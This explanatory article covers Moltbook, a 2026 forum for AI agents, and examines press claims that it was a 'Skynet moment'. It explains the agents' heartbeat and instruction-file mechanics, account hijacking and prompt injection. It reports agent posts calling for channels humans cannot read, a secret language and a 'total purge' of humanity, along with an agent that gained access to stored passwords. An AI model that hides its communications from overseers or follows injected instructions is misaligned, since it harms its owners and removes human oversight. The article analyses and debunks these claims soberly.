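# Press coverage of Moltbook as a "Skynet moment", and its critics

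## What Moltbook was and how agents posted on it

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The tech entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with accounts posting in topic forums called "submolts", commenting on each other's posts and voting them up or down. People may read the site, but its rules allow only agents to post. Within days, screenshots of agents discussing consciousness, religion and the end of humanity had spread across social media. For some weeks, news reports, newsletters and public figures presented Moltbook as a sign that AI agents were organising beyond human control.

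Some of them compared it to Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and turns on humanity when its operators try to switch it off. Applied to Moltbook, the comparison implies that the agents acted on their own decisions, shared hostile aims, hid from human observers and had the means to do harm. Others, including Elon Musk, spoke of the singularity, which Axios' *No humans needed* describes as a theorised time when technology surpasses human intelligence and people can't necessarily control what happens next. How well these descriptions fit Moltbook depends a good deal on how posts got onto the site.

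### What OpenClaw added to a language model

A language model takes in text and produces text. In a chatbot, a person types, the model answers, and nothing more happens until the person types again. An agent also has tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and a program that runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. One request can set off dozens of steps, with or without a person approving each one.

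OpenClaw is a program of this kind, and most agents on Moltbook ran on it. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025. By January it was called Clawdbot, after the AI company Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic complained about the trademark, so Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. Coverage from that week therefore uses all three names. The program is free and runs on the owner's own computer, and the owner talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes one agent that bargained with several car dealers over email and another that found a way to transcribe a voice message by converting the file and sending it to a transcription service. Owners extend their agents with "skills", bundles of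 written instructions that the model reads and follows.

Moltbook is a separate project that grew out of OpenClaw. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht bought a Mac mini, installed OpenClaw on it and named his agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta's chief executive. He then described to it a Reddit-like network where only agents could post directly, and he and the agent soon had a working prototype. Schlicht has said he wrote none of the code. He also put the agent in charge of running the site. "I have no idea what he's doing," he told NBC News, as quoted in Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts*.

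### One post, step by step

The person who sets up an agent, called its owner, picks a language model, connects the accounts the agent may use, and writes a text file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw feeds to the model in normal sessions. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises owners to fill this file with tone, opinions, humour and boundaries. It also supplies a ready-made prompt that has the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md, starting from the premise that it now has strong opinions. If an owner describes a brooding philosopher or a revolutionary in SOUL.md, the agent will tend to write posts to match, even if the owner doesn't ask for any particular post.

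An agent's everyday work can also affect what it posts. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blog post from the site's first days, describes an agent whose Indonesian owner had it remind his family to pray five times a day. When another agent posted about moving to a different language model, the prayer agent replied with an Islamic perspective. It could have picked up that theme from its everyday work, without the owner asking for it.

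To register an agent on Moltbook, its owner sends it a link to a second file, SKILL.md, and tells it to follow the instructions there. The agent sends Moltbook's server a name and a description of itself. The server returns a claim link and an API key, a secret code that the agent must include in every later request. The agent passes the link to its owner, who posts a verification message on X to activate the account. In version 1.7.0 of SKILL.md, Moltbook presented this tweet as a safeguard that limited each X account to one bot and made a person accountable for each bot's behaviour. The tweet shows that a person is behind the account, but it doesn't verify that an agent is using it.

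After that, the agent can post without being asked, because of a timer that OpenClaw calls the heartbeat. A language model runs only when called, so the heartbeat calls it at intervals with a standing prompt to read a checklist named HEARTBEAT.md and carry it out. Joining Moltbook adds an item to the checklist under which the agent must download more instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them if enough time has passed since its last visit. Willison immediately saw the danger that whoever controlled that server, whether Schlicht or an intruder, could send new instructions to every agent on the schedule.

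On each visit, the agent requests a batch of posts, for example the 25 most popular or the newest. The text of those posts goes into the model's input along with the instructions and the personality file, and the model produces a post, a comment, a vote or nothing. Anyone who wrote one of those posts, including a person posting under an agent's name, therefore has some influence on what the agent does next.

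Moltbook itself also suggested topics to agents, in a file called SKILL.md. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a statistical study of the site's first two weeks, quotes suggestions from the file, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life" and "share something you helped your human with today". The wording varied between versions, but version 1.7.0 also encouraged agents to start discussions about AI and compared a good member to a friend who texts the group chat regularly. A post about life as an AI could therefore follow a prompt from the site's operator even if nobody was watching the agent that wrote it.

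An agent posts through the API, the channel by which one program sends requests to another. The request holds the name of a submolt, a title, the text and the API key. It has no field for who composed the text, and the server accepts the same request from an agent, a simple script or a person typing at a command line. A copy of SKILL.md that Кошкин, in *AyliFox Agent*, uploaded to the skill library ClawHub contains a warning that anyone who gets hold of a key can impersonate the agent. On 31 January, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* revealed that outsiders could take over any account on the site.

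Agents could post on their own in this way, but owners could also direct them. SKILL.md told agents that "Your human can prompt you to do anything on Moltbook", and that they should not wait for the heartbeat when their owner asked. Astral Codex Ten sketches a likely range of prompts, from "Post about whatever you want", to a named topic, to text that the agent posts word for word. A human-influenced post is one that a person wrote, dictated or specifically prompted, but that appears under an agent's name. It looks exactly like any other post on the page.

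Astral Codex Ten also gives two reasons to doubt that people were dictating everything. Too many comments arrived too fast, and the blogger's own agent, when asked to take part, wrote comments much like the rest. These are good reasons to think that language models composed most of the text on Moltbook. They are weak evidence about who wrote the post in a single famous screenshot, and the same blog post concedes that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human.

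### How often the heartbeat woke an agent

Schlicht told NBC News that the heartbeat has agents check Moltbook about every 30 minutes, while Li gives an interval of four hours or more. The difference matters because Li's method for detecting human involvement relies on timing. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who steps in should make them less even.

The most likely explanation is that two separate intervals applied. OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a page of the software's manual. The 30-minute default predates Moltbook, since it appears in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a copy of the manual page from 16 January. Under the Moltbook item on the checklist, the agent was to check the site only if at least four hours had passed since its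 last check, both in version 1.7.0 of SKILL.md and in the version that Willison quoted on 30 January. An agent on default settings would therefore wake 48 times a day and visit Moltbook at most six times.

The copy that Кошкин uploaded, which is undated but looks later, gives the interval as 30 minutes instead of four hours, so Schlicht's figure may describe a change that was planned or already under way. Owners could also set a different interval, confine the heartbeat to certain hours of the day, or trigger it by hand. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour interval would yield only six posts a day at one per visit. Either many of them ran on a shorter cycle or they often posted more than once per visit. Posting at even intervals is therefore some evidence that an agent was on a timer, but nobody outside could be sure what interval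 it was supposed to follow.

### Timeline

- 24 November 2025: Steinberger publishes the first version of the software that becomes OpenClaw.
- 28 January 2026: Schlicht opens Moltbook.
- 30 January to 1 February: the site goes viral over a weekend. By 31 January it is receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, by Li's count.
- 1 to 3 February: Moltbook goes offline to repair the exposed database and resets every agent's API key, so that owners have to reconnect their agents. Li dates the start of the outage to 31 January in some passages and 1 February in another. Only 1 February fits the length that Li gives, about 44 hours, with a restart on the afternoon of 3 February.
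- Mid-February: Moltbook adds a test meant to keep humans out. Whoever submits a post must solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle in garbled text, within a time limit that suits a language model better than a person.
- 10 March: Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announces that it is buying Moltbook.

A person could get around the February test by writing a script that passed the puzzle to a language model and sent back the answer. The test also didn't prevent the most common way of steering a post, because an agent that solved the puzzle unaided could still submit its owner's words.

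Sobhan (2026), in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*, reports that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. Meta did not disclose the price. In a statement published in full in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised the founders' way of connecting agents through an "always-on directory" and looked forward to agents that work for people and businesses. The statement shows a commercial interest in helping agents find one another, but implies no view on whether Moltbook's agents had been acting by themselves in January.

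### The token and the registration figures

A cryptocurrency token called MOLT launched alongside the site. It was a memecoin, meaning that its price depended almost entirely on attention. Over the viral weekend, Axios reported that it had risen more than 1,800% in 24 hours. The rise sped up after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X. Anyone who held MOLT had a financial motive to write posts that made the site look momentous, though this doesn't show that any holders did.

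The number of agents, which Moltbook displayed on its front page, also drew attention. A screenshot that Willison published shows 32,912 agents and only 3,130 posts on 30 January. Five days after Schlicht began, Platformer found the site claiming 1.5 million agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the claimed total had passed 1.6 million by 5 February, but the security firm Wiz could find only about 17,000 human owners behind the agents.

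These totals count registrations, and registering took a single automated request, made before the owner's tweet. Far fewer accounts were active. Li collected every public post and some comments up to 10 February and found 55,932 distinct authors. Moltbook later began to show accounts with verified owners separately. The site is still running under Meta, and on 6 June 2026 it claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or about 7%, had a verified human owner.

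## News reports that compared Moltbook to Skynet

At the end of January the Hindustan Times, an Indian newspaper, ran an article headlined "AI agents have found each other, and humans are no longer in charge". Another website, Infinity Compliance, reposted the full text as *AI agents have found each other*. The writer presents Moltbook in the opening sentence as a first glimpse of a "potential Skynet moment redux", then explains the reference for readers who don't know the films.

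*AI agents have found each other* (2026), an entry on the news monitor Hagg.ai, appeared when Moltbook was about three days old. The entry lists hindustantimes.com as the source and 31 January as the date. The article quotes a post from "today" by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, and Axios dates that post to Friday 30 January.

The writer starts with three posts. In one, agents discussed a language that people wouldn't understand. In another, an agent mocked a person for asking it to summarise a PDF. The third was about the need for an encrypted space that neither the server nor humans could read. The PDF complaint is a joke, so it seems out of place in a list of reasons to think of Skynet.

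The writer concedes that it was "not very clear" how agents found each other on Moltbook or how their topics came about, but later asserts that there was "no orchestration or predefined coordination". Without knowing where the topics came from, the writer could not rule out that somebody had supplied them. In fact, owners sent their agents to the site, and Moltbook's instruction file suggested things to talk about.

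The most worrying story in the article comes from an agent called Clawd42. By its own account, it was auditing which files it could reach, and it ran a command to test whether it could access the Keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. A password prompt appeared, the owner typed in the password without checking what had triggered it, and the agent gained the key to 120 saved passwords. The writer concludes that agents are "now explicitly modelling humans as probable obstacles". But the post describes an accident during a task that a person had set, and the article has no confirmation from the owner that any of it happened. If it did happen, it was a real security failure, though one caused by the owner's carelessness rather than a hostile agent.

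Another story didn't take place on Moltbook. Alex Finn, who runs a company that helps people grow their audience on X, posted that an agent named Henry had got itself a phone number overnight and rung him in the morning. The writer comments that the agent "did not ask for permission". Finn's post is the only source for that too.

Near the end, the writer states that "there is no Skynet", then adds "At least not, for now" and calls the real situation "arguably more destabilising". By this point the argument has changed. The writer makes a better point in the middle of the article, which is that an agent with memory and deep access to a computer can be dangerous without any malicious intent. That worry is reasonable even if agents haven't found each other and people haven't lost control of them.

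The article also seems hastily written. It gives Clawdbot as an earlier name for Moltbook, but Clawdbot was an earlier name for OpenClaw. It reports about 2,100 agents, far fewer than Willison's screenshot of 30 January shows.

The same newspaper also covered Moltbook more plainly. On 30 January it published a piece by Prakriti Deb headlined "What Is Moltbook? 5 key facts about the AI-only social media platform". The piece also included Karpathy's remark, but its headline did not suggest a loss of control. The newspaper still presented the site's rule as fact by calling the platform "AI-only", as did many reports that never mentioned Skynet.

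### The posts behind the stories

Most of the alarming material came from a handful of posts. Reporters quoted most freely from "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", posted by an account named "evil". The New York Post covered it in a story that the blog Awesome Capital reposted on 31 January as *Moltbook is new social media platform exclusively for AI* (2026). The story ranks the manifesto among the site's most popular posts. In a half-joking tone, it describes bots chatting away from "smelly humans" and "ready to delete humanity".

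The manifesto describes humans as a failure, "made of rot and greed", who used AI as slaves. *Moltbook Mirror*, in Pakistan's Express Tribune, also quotes it as calling humans a "biological error" to be "corrected by fire". The quoted passages are threatening but don't describe a plan.

Reporters disagreed on the wording. In The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the agent calls the age of humans a nightmare "that we will end now". *‘We Are the New Gods’* (Small, 2026), a short article in the business magazine Entrepreneur, has "that will end now" and omits the words "Now, we wake up" without marking the gap. The wording with "we" is a threat by the agents, while the other is closer to a prophecy. At least one version is wrong, which suggests that someone copied the quotation from a secondhand source.

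Other outlets acknowledged that they were repeating earlier coverage. We Got This Covered's *AI agents just launched their own social media platform* credits its account of the manifesto to the British tabloid The Sun and adds that the *Terminator* films "seem quite real now". Futurism reported that the investor Bryan Johnson had shared a screenshot of the manifesto. It was one post from one account, but a reader could easily have seen it in five places that week and taken it for a trend.

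Another much-quoted post called for private channels where "nobody (not the server, not even the humans) can read what agents say". Fortune (2026) includes the end of the sentence, "unless they choose to share", but the Hindustan Times left it out, which makes the request sound more sinister. The full request is roughly for what end-to-end encryption already gives people on WhatsApp. The origin of such posts was also doubtful. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* cites a check of the three most viral screenshots on this theme by Harlan Stewart, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He traced two to people marketing messaging apps and found no real post behind the third.

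Claims about an agent-only language grew stronger as they spread. Futurism described posts discussing how to create one, so that agents could talk "without human oversight". Michigan Public (2026), carrying a report by the US broadcaster NPR, likewise wrote that agents had "discussed creating" a language. Live Science went further, saying the bots claimed to be "inventing secret languages". Newspapers had already panicked in 2017 over a supposed secret language between Facebook chatbots, as Fortune (2026) recalled on 3 February.

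The biggest distortion concerns a post titled "The humans are screenshotting us". Madras Courier's *Moltbook And The Rise Of Machine Societies* treats it as a turning point after which many agents began to use encryption and other methods to shield their conversations, "an early and rudimentary form of counter-surveillance". The Hindustan Times quoted what is evidently the same post, in which an agent called eudaemon_0 denies this. People who share the screenshots "think we're hiding from them", the agent writes. "We're not." The denial proves little, but the post can't serve as evidence that agents had begun to hide their conversations.

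The reports also describe Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that they say had five tenets, a scripture called the Book of Molt and, within 48 hours, 64 "prophets". Axios lists "Memory is sacred" as a core belief, which fits programs that lose whatever they don't write to a file. Nothing the reports quote from the religion is hostile to people. It mattered to the coverage because it suggested that the programs had formed a society, and several writers presented it alongside the manifesto as if both belonged to one movement.

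The same sort of material could also pass for comedy. NPR quoted "Your human might shut you down tomorrow. Are you backed up?" as an example of the bots' sense of humour. A writer comparing Moltbook to Skynet could have used that line in a headline, because Skynet also resists being switched off.

### Claims and caveats compared

The table lists seven reports from the first week or so. *AI agents are now talking to each other online* (Padmanabhan, 2026) appeared in the Indian magazine Business Today. *AI just created its own religion. Should we be worried about Moltbook?* is an opinion column in the London business paper City AM by Lewis Liu, who heads an AI company.

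| Report | Headline or opening | Strongest claim | What it rested on | Where the caveat stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindustan Times, reposted by Infinity Compliance | "AI agents have found each other, and humans are no longer in charge" | A "potential Skynet moment redux" | Screenshots of posts; Karpathy and Finn on X | Near the end, then partly withdrawn |
| Axios | "No humans needed: New AI platform takes industry by storm" | "It's not science fiction. It's happening right now" | One quoted post; remarks on X; other outlets' reports | In a "Reality check" shortly before the end |
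| Business Today, by Padmanabhan | "AI agents are now talking to each other online and experts are worried" | Agents post and argue "all without human input" | The site's description and figures; Willison's blog | None about who wrote the posts |
| Live Science | "threatens a 'total purge' of humanity — but some experts say it's a hoax" | Bots have claimed to be planning a purge | Viral posts | In the headline and much of the text |
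| Entrepreneur, by Small | "'We Are the New Gods' … And They're Plotting Against Humans" | Agents talk "without humans monitoring what they say" | The "evil" post; Musk's one-word reply on X | None |
| City AM, by Liu | "AI just created its own religion. Should we be worried about Moltbook?" | "No humans were involved" | Accounts of Crustafarianism; the site's agent count | Several paragraphs down, then at length |
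| The Standard | Opens with concern over "alarming anti-human messages" | Agents say they will end the age of humans | The "evil" post | Last sentence |

Small's claim that nobody was monitoring the agents is false, since anyone could read Moltbook and the article itself quotes it. The Standard named Steinberger as the site's creator and reported 1.5 million "active" agents, although that was the number of registrations. It acknowledged that such networks may encourage role-play, and in the same sentence warned that unsupervised AI communities might develop harmful collective beliefs.

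Liu's column is a stranger case because its opening claim conflicts with Liu's later caveats. It first says that "No humans were involved" in the religion, but Liu then writes that it is "extremely difficult" to separate what is real from what people made up or prompted. Liu later points out that models are very good at role-play, and puts a low probability on real emergent intelligence. These caveats are sensible, but a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have seen only the one claim that Liu couldn't support.

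Unlike most of the others, the column gives a reason to take the site seriously. A single ant is not very clever, but a colony can find food miles away and regulate the temperature of its nest without anyone in command. A million simple agents might likewise do together what none could do alone. But the analogy depends on the agents working on something together and on there being about a million of them, and Li found that far fewer accounts had posted.

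Padmanabhan's headline could also mislead readers about what the expert fears. The expert, Willison, is worried about security, particularly a weakness called prompt injection, and nobody in the article is worried about agents rising up. An agent can't reliably tell its owner's commands from other text it reads, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email. If the agent can also see private data and send messages, the attacker can have it pass the data on.

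Axios stated clearly that agents on Moltbook are "human-built and human-directed". But its story ends by quoting people this caveat had just contradicted, with a post declaring "We're in the singularity" and Musk's answer, "Yeah." Of the seven reports, Live Science did best at presenting the claims alongside the doubts about them, though "hoax" is also an exaggeration, because language models probably did write most of what was on the site.

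None of the seven reports identifies the person behind "evil" or quotes an interview with the owner of any agent whose post it used. Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't* notes that much of the material had reached the public as screenshots on X. Even a genuine screenshot of a post doesn't show what the owner had told the agent beforehand.

### One Associated Press story under several headlines

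On 6 February, Fortune ran a story with a headline about agents that "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans". The text came from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories other outlets reprint, often under their own headlines.

*Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) is more sceptical than its title suggests. Huamani writes in the second sentence that people can get onto the site by hijacking it and role-playing as AI, "as some appear to be doing". Later sections cover whether the posts are authentic and the site's security holes. A Wiz researcher told AP of directing a single agent to register a million accounts.

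The overthrow appears in part of one sentence about three-quarters of the way down, under the subheading "Skynet is not here, experts say". Huamani lists posts about "overthrowing" humans, with the word in quotation marks, alongside philosophical musings and the religion, and reports that they "have raised eyebrows". Huamani quotes no such post and describes no plan, and the word "plot" doesn't appear in the body.

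Below Fortune's headline, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies AI, says the posts sound as they do because the models learned from Reddit threads and science fiction about AI. An agent told to post something, he says, will produce a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. The headline also says Moltbook alarmed the tech world, whereas Huamani describes that world as split "between excitement and skepticism".

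The body is only partly dismissive, however. Stewart, who doubted many of the viral posts, told AP that agents which carry out tasks autonomously are "not science fiction". Axios had used the same phrase a week earlier about agents comparing notes on their owners. Stewart was making the narrower, more defensible point that AI companies openly aim to build very capable autonomous agents and are making progress.

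AP News (2026) ran the story under a very different headline from Fortune's, "Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook". Local broadcasters The Answer Detroit (2026) and FOX21 kept that wording. The Altoona Mirror (2026), a Pennsylvania newspaper, shortened it to "Bubble bursting on AI social site", and the Arab Times in Kuwait led with security fears and distrust.

India TV's rewrite of the story, Gupta's *Moltbook*, has a neutral headline and a subheading that calls Skynet comparisons premature. An academic told AP that agents "are coming to us normies", but Gupta quotes the academic as saying they are "coming to regular users". This is harmless, but it shows how wording can change between outlets, as it did with the manifesto.

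So Fortune added the plot to overthrow humans, though it had reason to doubt it. Three days earlier, the magazine had published *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), which reported that the talk of plotting extinction looked largely fake and that researchers saw the site mainly as a warning about the security of an internet full of agents.

The example also shows why it would be hard to measure how alarmed the press was. Someone sorting stories by headline would count Fortune's as alarmed and the Altoona Mirror's as sceptical, though both ran AP's text. The reports discussed here can't show what share of all coverage compared Moltbook to Skynet, because they are a selection and several were chosen for being striking. The one available count covers mentions of the topic, not news reports sorted by what they claimed. YouScan, a company that sells social media monitoring,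 tallied 163,280 mentions of Moltbook and the "agent internet" in the United States, 26,700 in Japan and 20,710 in India, and describes Americans as the more anxious audience.

### The four claims in the Skynet comparison

Anyone who calls Moltbook a Skynet moment is making four claims. Each can be true or false independently, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

1. The agents acted on their own decision. Liu and Padmanabhan both asserted this, and Sidhu, in *AI Bots Unite Overnight*, an Indian newspaper column, has them posting "not as human sockpuppets, but as software entities". That software sent the posts doesn't settle the matter, because an agent can post its owner's words. The evidence that would help is evidence about the owner: what the agent's instructions were, whether it kept to its timer, or who controlled the account.

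2. The agents shared hostile aims. For this the reports have the manifesto and a few posts like it. One account's text can't establish a shared aim, and a high vote count may only mean that a post was entertaining. A stronger case would need many agents with different owners returning to the same goal over time, preferably with some attempt to act on it.

3. The agents hid from human observers. What the reports quote are proposals to hide, and the agents made them on a public forum. Moltbook did have private messages, which The Standard lists among its ordinary features. But the messages sat in the site's own database, and AP reported that a Wiz researcher had got into them with ease. To support this claim, somebody would have to find a code or channel that agents actually used and that people couldn't read.

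4. The agents had the means to do harm. The reports are on firmest ground here. OpenClaw agents could open files, use passwords and send messages, and Liu was right to be alarmed by that. Most of the harm that security researchers described, though, would come from people who hijack an agent or trick it with hidden instructions, and it requires no hostility on the agent's part. Leaking a password is also much easier than overthrowing anybody. One company founder told Liu of trying to use the software for simple morning reminders. The reminders were wrong, and eventually the agent forgot to send them.

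## Claims by technologists and newsletter writers that agents had become autonomous

Reporters who wrote that Moltbook's agents were posting on their own could point to experts who seemed to agree. Within one weekend a co-founder of OpenAI had compared the site to science fiction, Elon Musk had mentioned the singularity, and several AI newsletters had announced a milestone. Some of these people knew far more about language models than the reporters who quoted them, so their surprise counts for something. How much it counts depends on what they had actually seen, and on what they meant by "autonomous". People used the word that week for at least three different things:

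- An agent may act without a person approving each step. An owner asks for a flight, and the agent compares prices, fills in the forms and pays.
- An agent may choose its own topics. The timer wakes it, it reads some posts, and it writes about losing its memory although its owner never brought that up. This is a matter of degree, because the personality file, the site's suggestions and other agents' posts all push it one way or another.
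- An agent may pursue an aim that no person gave it. An agent set up to sort email would, say, start saving money for a server of its own and keep at it for days.

Skynet is frightening because it has its own aims, but agents that merely act without approval are risky too. Elia Zaitsev of the security firm CrowdStrike told the tech newsletter Big Technology that "small failures compound very quickly" when agents act independently at machine speed.

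### Karpathy's two posts

In his first post about Moltbook, on Friday 30 January, Andrej Karpathy called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". "Takeoff" means a period in which AI improves too fast for people to keep up. Karpathy added that agents were "self-organizing" and discussing "even how to speak privately". That mostly describes agents choosing topics and gathering in forums, though readers could easily take it to mean more.

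The evidence offered was weak. Karpathy shared screenshots of a post asking for spaces that humans couldn't observe, but Business Today (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review as finding that a person posing as a bot had written it. MIT Technology Review has since worded this less firmly, and the agent eudaemon_0 claimed the post as its own. Either way, someone had a product to promote, as the blogger Scott Alexander found that eudaemon_0's owner had made the messaging app the agent favoured.

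A language model plainly could write such a post, and Karpathy, who has worked on neural networks for years, could judge that better than most people. But expertise in AI doesn't help much in determining whether a model wrote it unprompted, because that depends on what the owner did. Platformer concluded that it can be impossible to tell whether an individual post is the work of a bot or of a person with "a heavy hand".

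People soon accused Karpathy of overhyping the site, and late that same Friday he published a much longer post. He conceded that much of Moltbook was spam, scams and "explicitly prompted and fake posts". He called it a "dumpster fire" and advised people not to run the software on their own computers. He had tried it only on an isolated machine, and wrote that "even then I was scared".

In the second half of the post, Karpathy defended his original excitement. He wrote that language models had talked to each other in a loop before, but never so many agents (150,000 at that moment), each with its own data and tools, reading and writing in one shared place. The effects of such a network were hard to predict, he wrote, and might include text that spreads between agents like a virus. He doubted the Skynet comparison, writing "I don't really know that we are getting a coordinated 'skynet'", but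 was certain that people were getting "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale". He said he had perhaps overhyped what was on the site that day, but not "large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle".

The 150,000 figure probably counts registrations, but even Li's much lower count of accounts that had posted is very large for an experiment of this kind. Karpathy describes agents that act without approval and have tools, but he doesn't claim in either post that they had aims of their own. In the longer post he does say, in brackets, that Moltbook resembles the early stages of AI takeover stories, "the toddler version", so reporters didn't invent the association.

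Most outlets reported only half of Karpathy's comments. NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots*, a story about fake posts, quotes him in its subheading as calling the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff", omitting the word "adjacent", which made the original a comparison. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, reported his security warning instead. Karpathy's advice was firm, but "begging" is an exaggeration, and the headline's "disaster waiting to happen" comes from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who was describing OpenClaw.

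The AP story in Fortune reports that Karpathy praised the site and "later backtracked", and Futurism likewise describes Moltbook's biggest promoters as walking back their remarks. A reader of either story would think that Karpathy had changed sides, which is half right. In his second post, he acknowledged a good deal of fakery that he hadn't mentioned in the first, but he wrote it within hours and repeated his claim about scale at greater length.

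### Musk and Altman

Musk joined in on Saturday 31 January, writing "Just the very early stages of the singularity." He added that humanity was using "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun". These brief comments, along with his "Yeah" from the day before, circulated around the world.

Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, describes Musk's remark as ominous and presents it as a warning in the headline. The sentence about the Sun reads more like a comment on how much growth lies ahead. According to the Daily Dot, Musk was quoting a long post in which Karpathy explained "why this is all good rather than terrible". That seems to have been Karpathy's long post of Friday night. If so, the description is very inaccurate, since much of that post lists hazards.

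Musk's remark is very weak evidence that agents had become autonomous. He didn't mention anything an agent did, and he owns an AI company, xAI, that benefits when people believe in rapid progress. His claim is also hard to disprove, since almost any advance in computing could count as a very early stage of the singularity. He didn't say that agents acted unsupervised, chose their topics or had their own aims, so a reader can take the remark to mean any of these.

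Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less enthusiastic about the site. At a Cisco conference in San Francisco on 3 February, he said "Moltbook maybe (is a passing fad) but OpenClaw is not", according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026). The reporter supplied the words in brackets, so "fad" may have come from the question. Altman added that the combination of code and "generalized computer use" would last, the latter meaning that a model can operate ordinary programs much as a person does.

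Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* opens with a looser paraphrase, in which Altman praises technology that "let bots act on their own". The quoted words describe a capability that a person can switch on and direct. But Altman had bigger hopes for it. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's Altman on fully AI companies, open source, infrastructure* (2026) reports that at the same event he predicted "full AI companies" whose software deals with the outside world.

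Altman also had a commercial interest in OpenClaw when he praised it on 3 February, or soon would. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired Steinberger twelve days later and promised to keep supporting OpenClaw as an open-source project. Nothing in these reports shows that the two sides were already talking on 3 February.

The Jerusalem Post reported that Mike Krieger of Anthropic, speaking at the same conference, said most people weren't ready to give AI full autonomy over their computers. In this usage, autonomy is a permission that an owner grants or withholds, so an agent can have it without having broken free.

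### Clark, Mowshowitz and Alexander

Three newsletter writers with large followings in the AI world looked at the site for longer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models powered many of the agents, calls Moltbook a "wright brothers demo" in *Import AI 443*, written on Sunday 1 February. Clark writes that most earlier demonstrations of agents working together had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of them, while this one had tens of thousands on the messy, real internet.

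Clark and Karpathy both say that nothing of Moltbook's size had existed before, and they are credible because they know what researchers had tried. Their claim is about scale, so it would hold even if people had written the posts in every famous screenshot.

Clark has less support for describing the conversation as "derived from and driven by AI agents, rather than people". The essay bases this on the experience of scrolling through the site, which Clark likens to a Reddit where 90% of the posters are aliens pretending to be human, and doesn't discuss what owners had told their agents. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of a podcast critical of AI hype, names Clark among the people who were "reading emergence into" the text. That is a fair objection to the impression of alien minds, but it doesn't address the comparison with earlier demonstrations.

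In most of the essay, Clark asks questions about the future and does not claim that the agents had plans in January. He asks what happens when agents have a currency to trade in or offer people money for doing tasks, and when developers train new models on the site's best discussions. He expects people to need "translation agents" to follow such places, and worries about whether those agents would stay loyal.

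Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, judged that "the bulk of what happened on Moltbook was real" but that the more viral a post was, the more likely it was that somebody had faked or engineered it. He found the site imitative and rather dull, but thought it mattered because researchers had already seen close variants of nearly all this behaviour elsewhere, and here the public could watch it while the agents were still weak. The main strength of this argument is that it doesn't depend on any one post being genuine. However, it concerns what language models tend to do, so it can't establish whether a particular agent was following instructions. He advised that owners could connect an agent to Moltbook or trust it with private information, but should never do both.

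Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, changed emphasis between two posts. In the first, from the site's opening days, he was delighted. He placed Moltbook somewhere between "AIs imitating a social network" and "AIs actually having a social network" and, like Mollick, pointed to the models' training on Reddit. It seemed new to him that the agents were playing themselves. One agent told a story about helping its owner, which other agents doubted, and Alexander then found an eight-month-old Reddit comment that appeared to confirm it. He couldn't say how the agent knew, and wondered whether the owner had suggested the post.

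The second post, *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, appeared on 2 February and offered a way to test such stories. It sets aside whether agents are conscious and asks whether what they write has real causes and real effects. If an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site, a real cause would be an actual project that was going badly, and a real effect would be the agent picking different work when given the choice the next day. Similarly, a Moltbook religion that forbids the use of tools on the Sabbath would have a real effect if programmers found their agents idle one day a week.

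By this test, Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". One agent thanked another for a useful workflow and said that it "used to spend weeks" debating how to design software, which no agent does. Another planned a strike for 1 March, and two others offered to join. Some agents advertised a marketplace where agents could pay people for small jobs, one of the developments Clark had asked about, but nobody signed up. The best candidate for a real effect was an agent's promise to pay others a dollar in cryptocurrency for reviewing a product. At least one seems to have done the work and collected the money.

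Alexander's explanation was that the agents couldn't stick with anything. Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind many of them, had a "time horizon" of about four hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person that long. An agent could write a religious manifesto within that limit but not build a following. After a few days the site was "a graveyard of abandoned projects". The four-hour figure comes from programming tasks, and Alexander noted that people dispute how far it applies to anything else.

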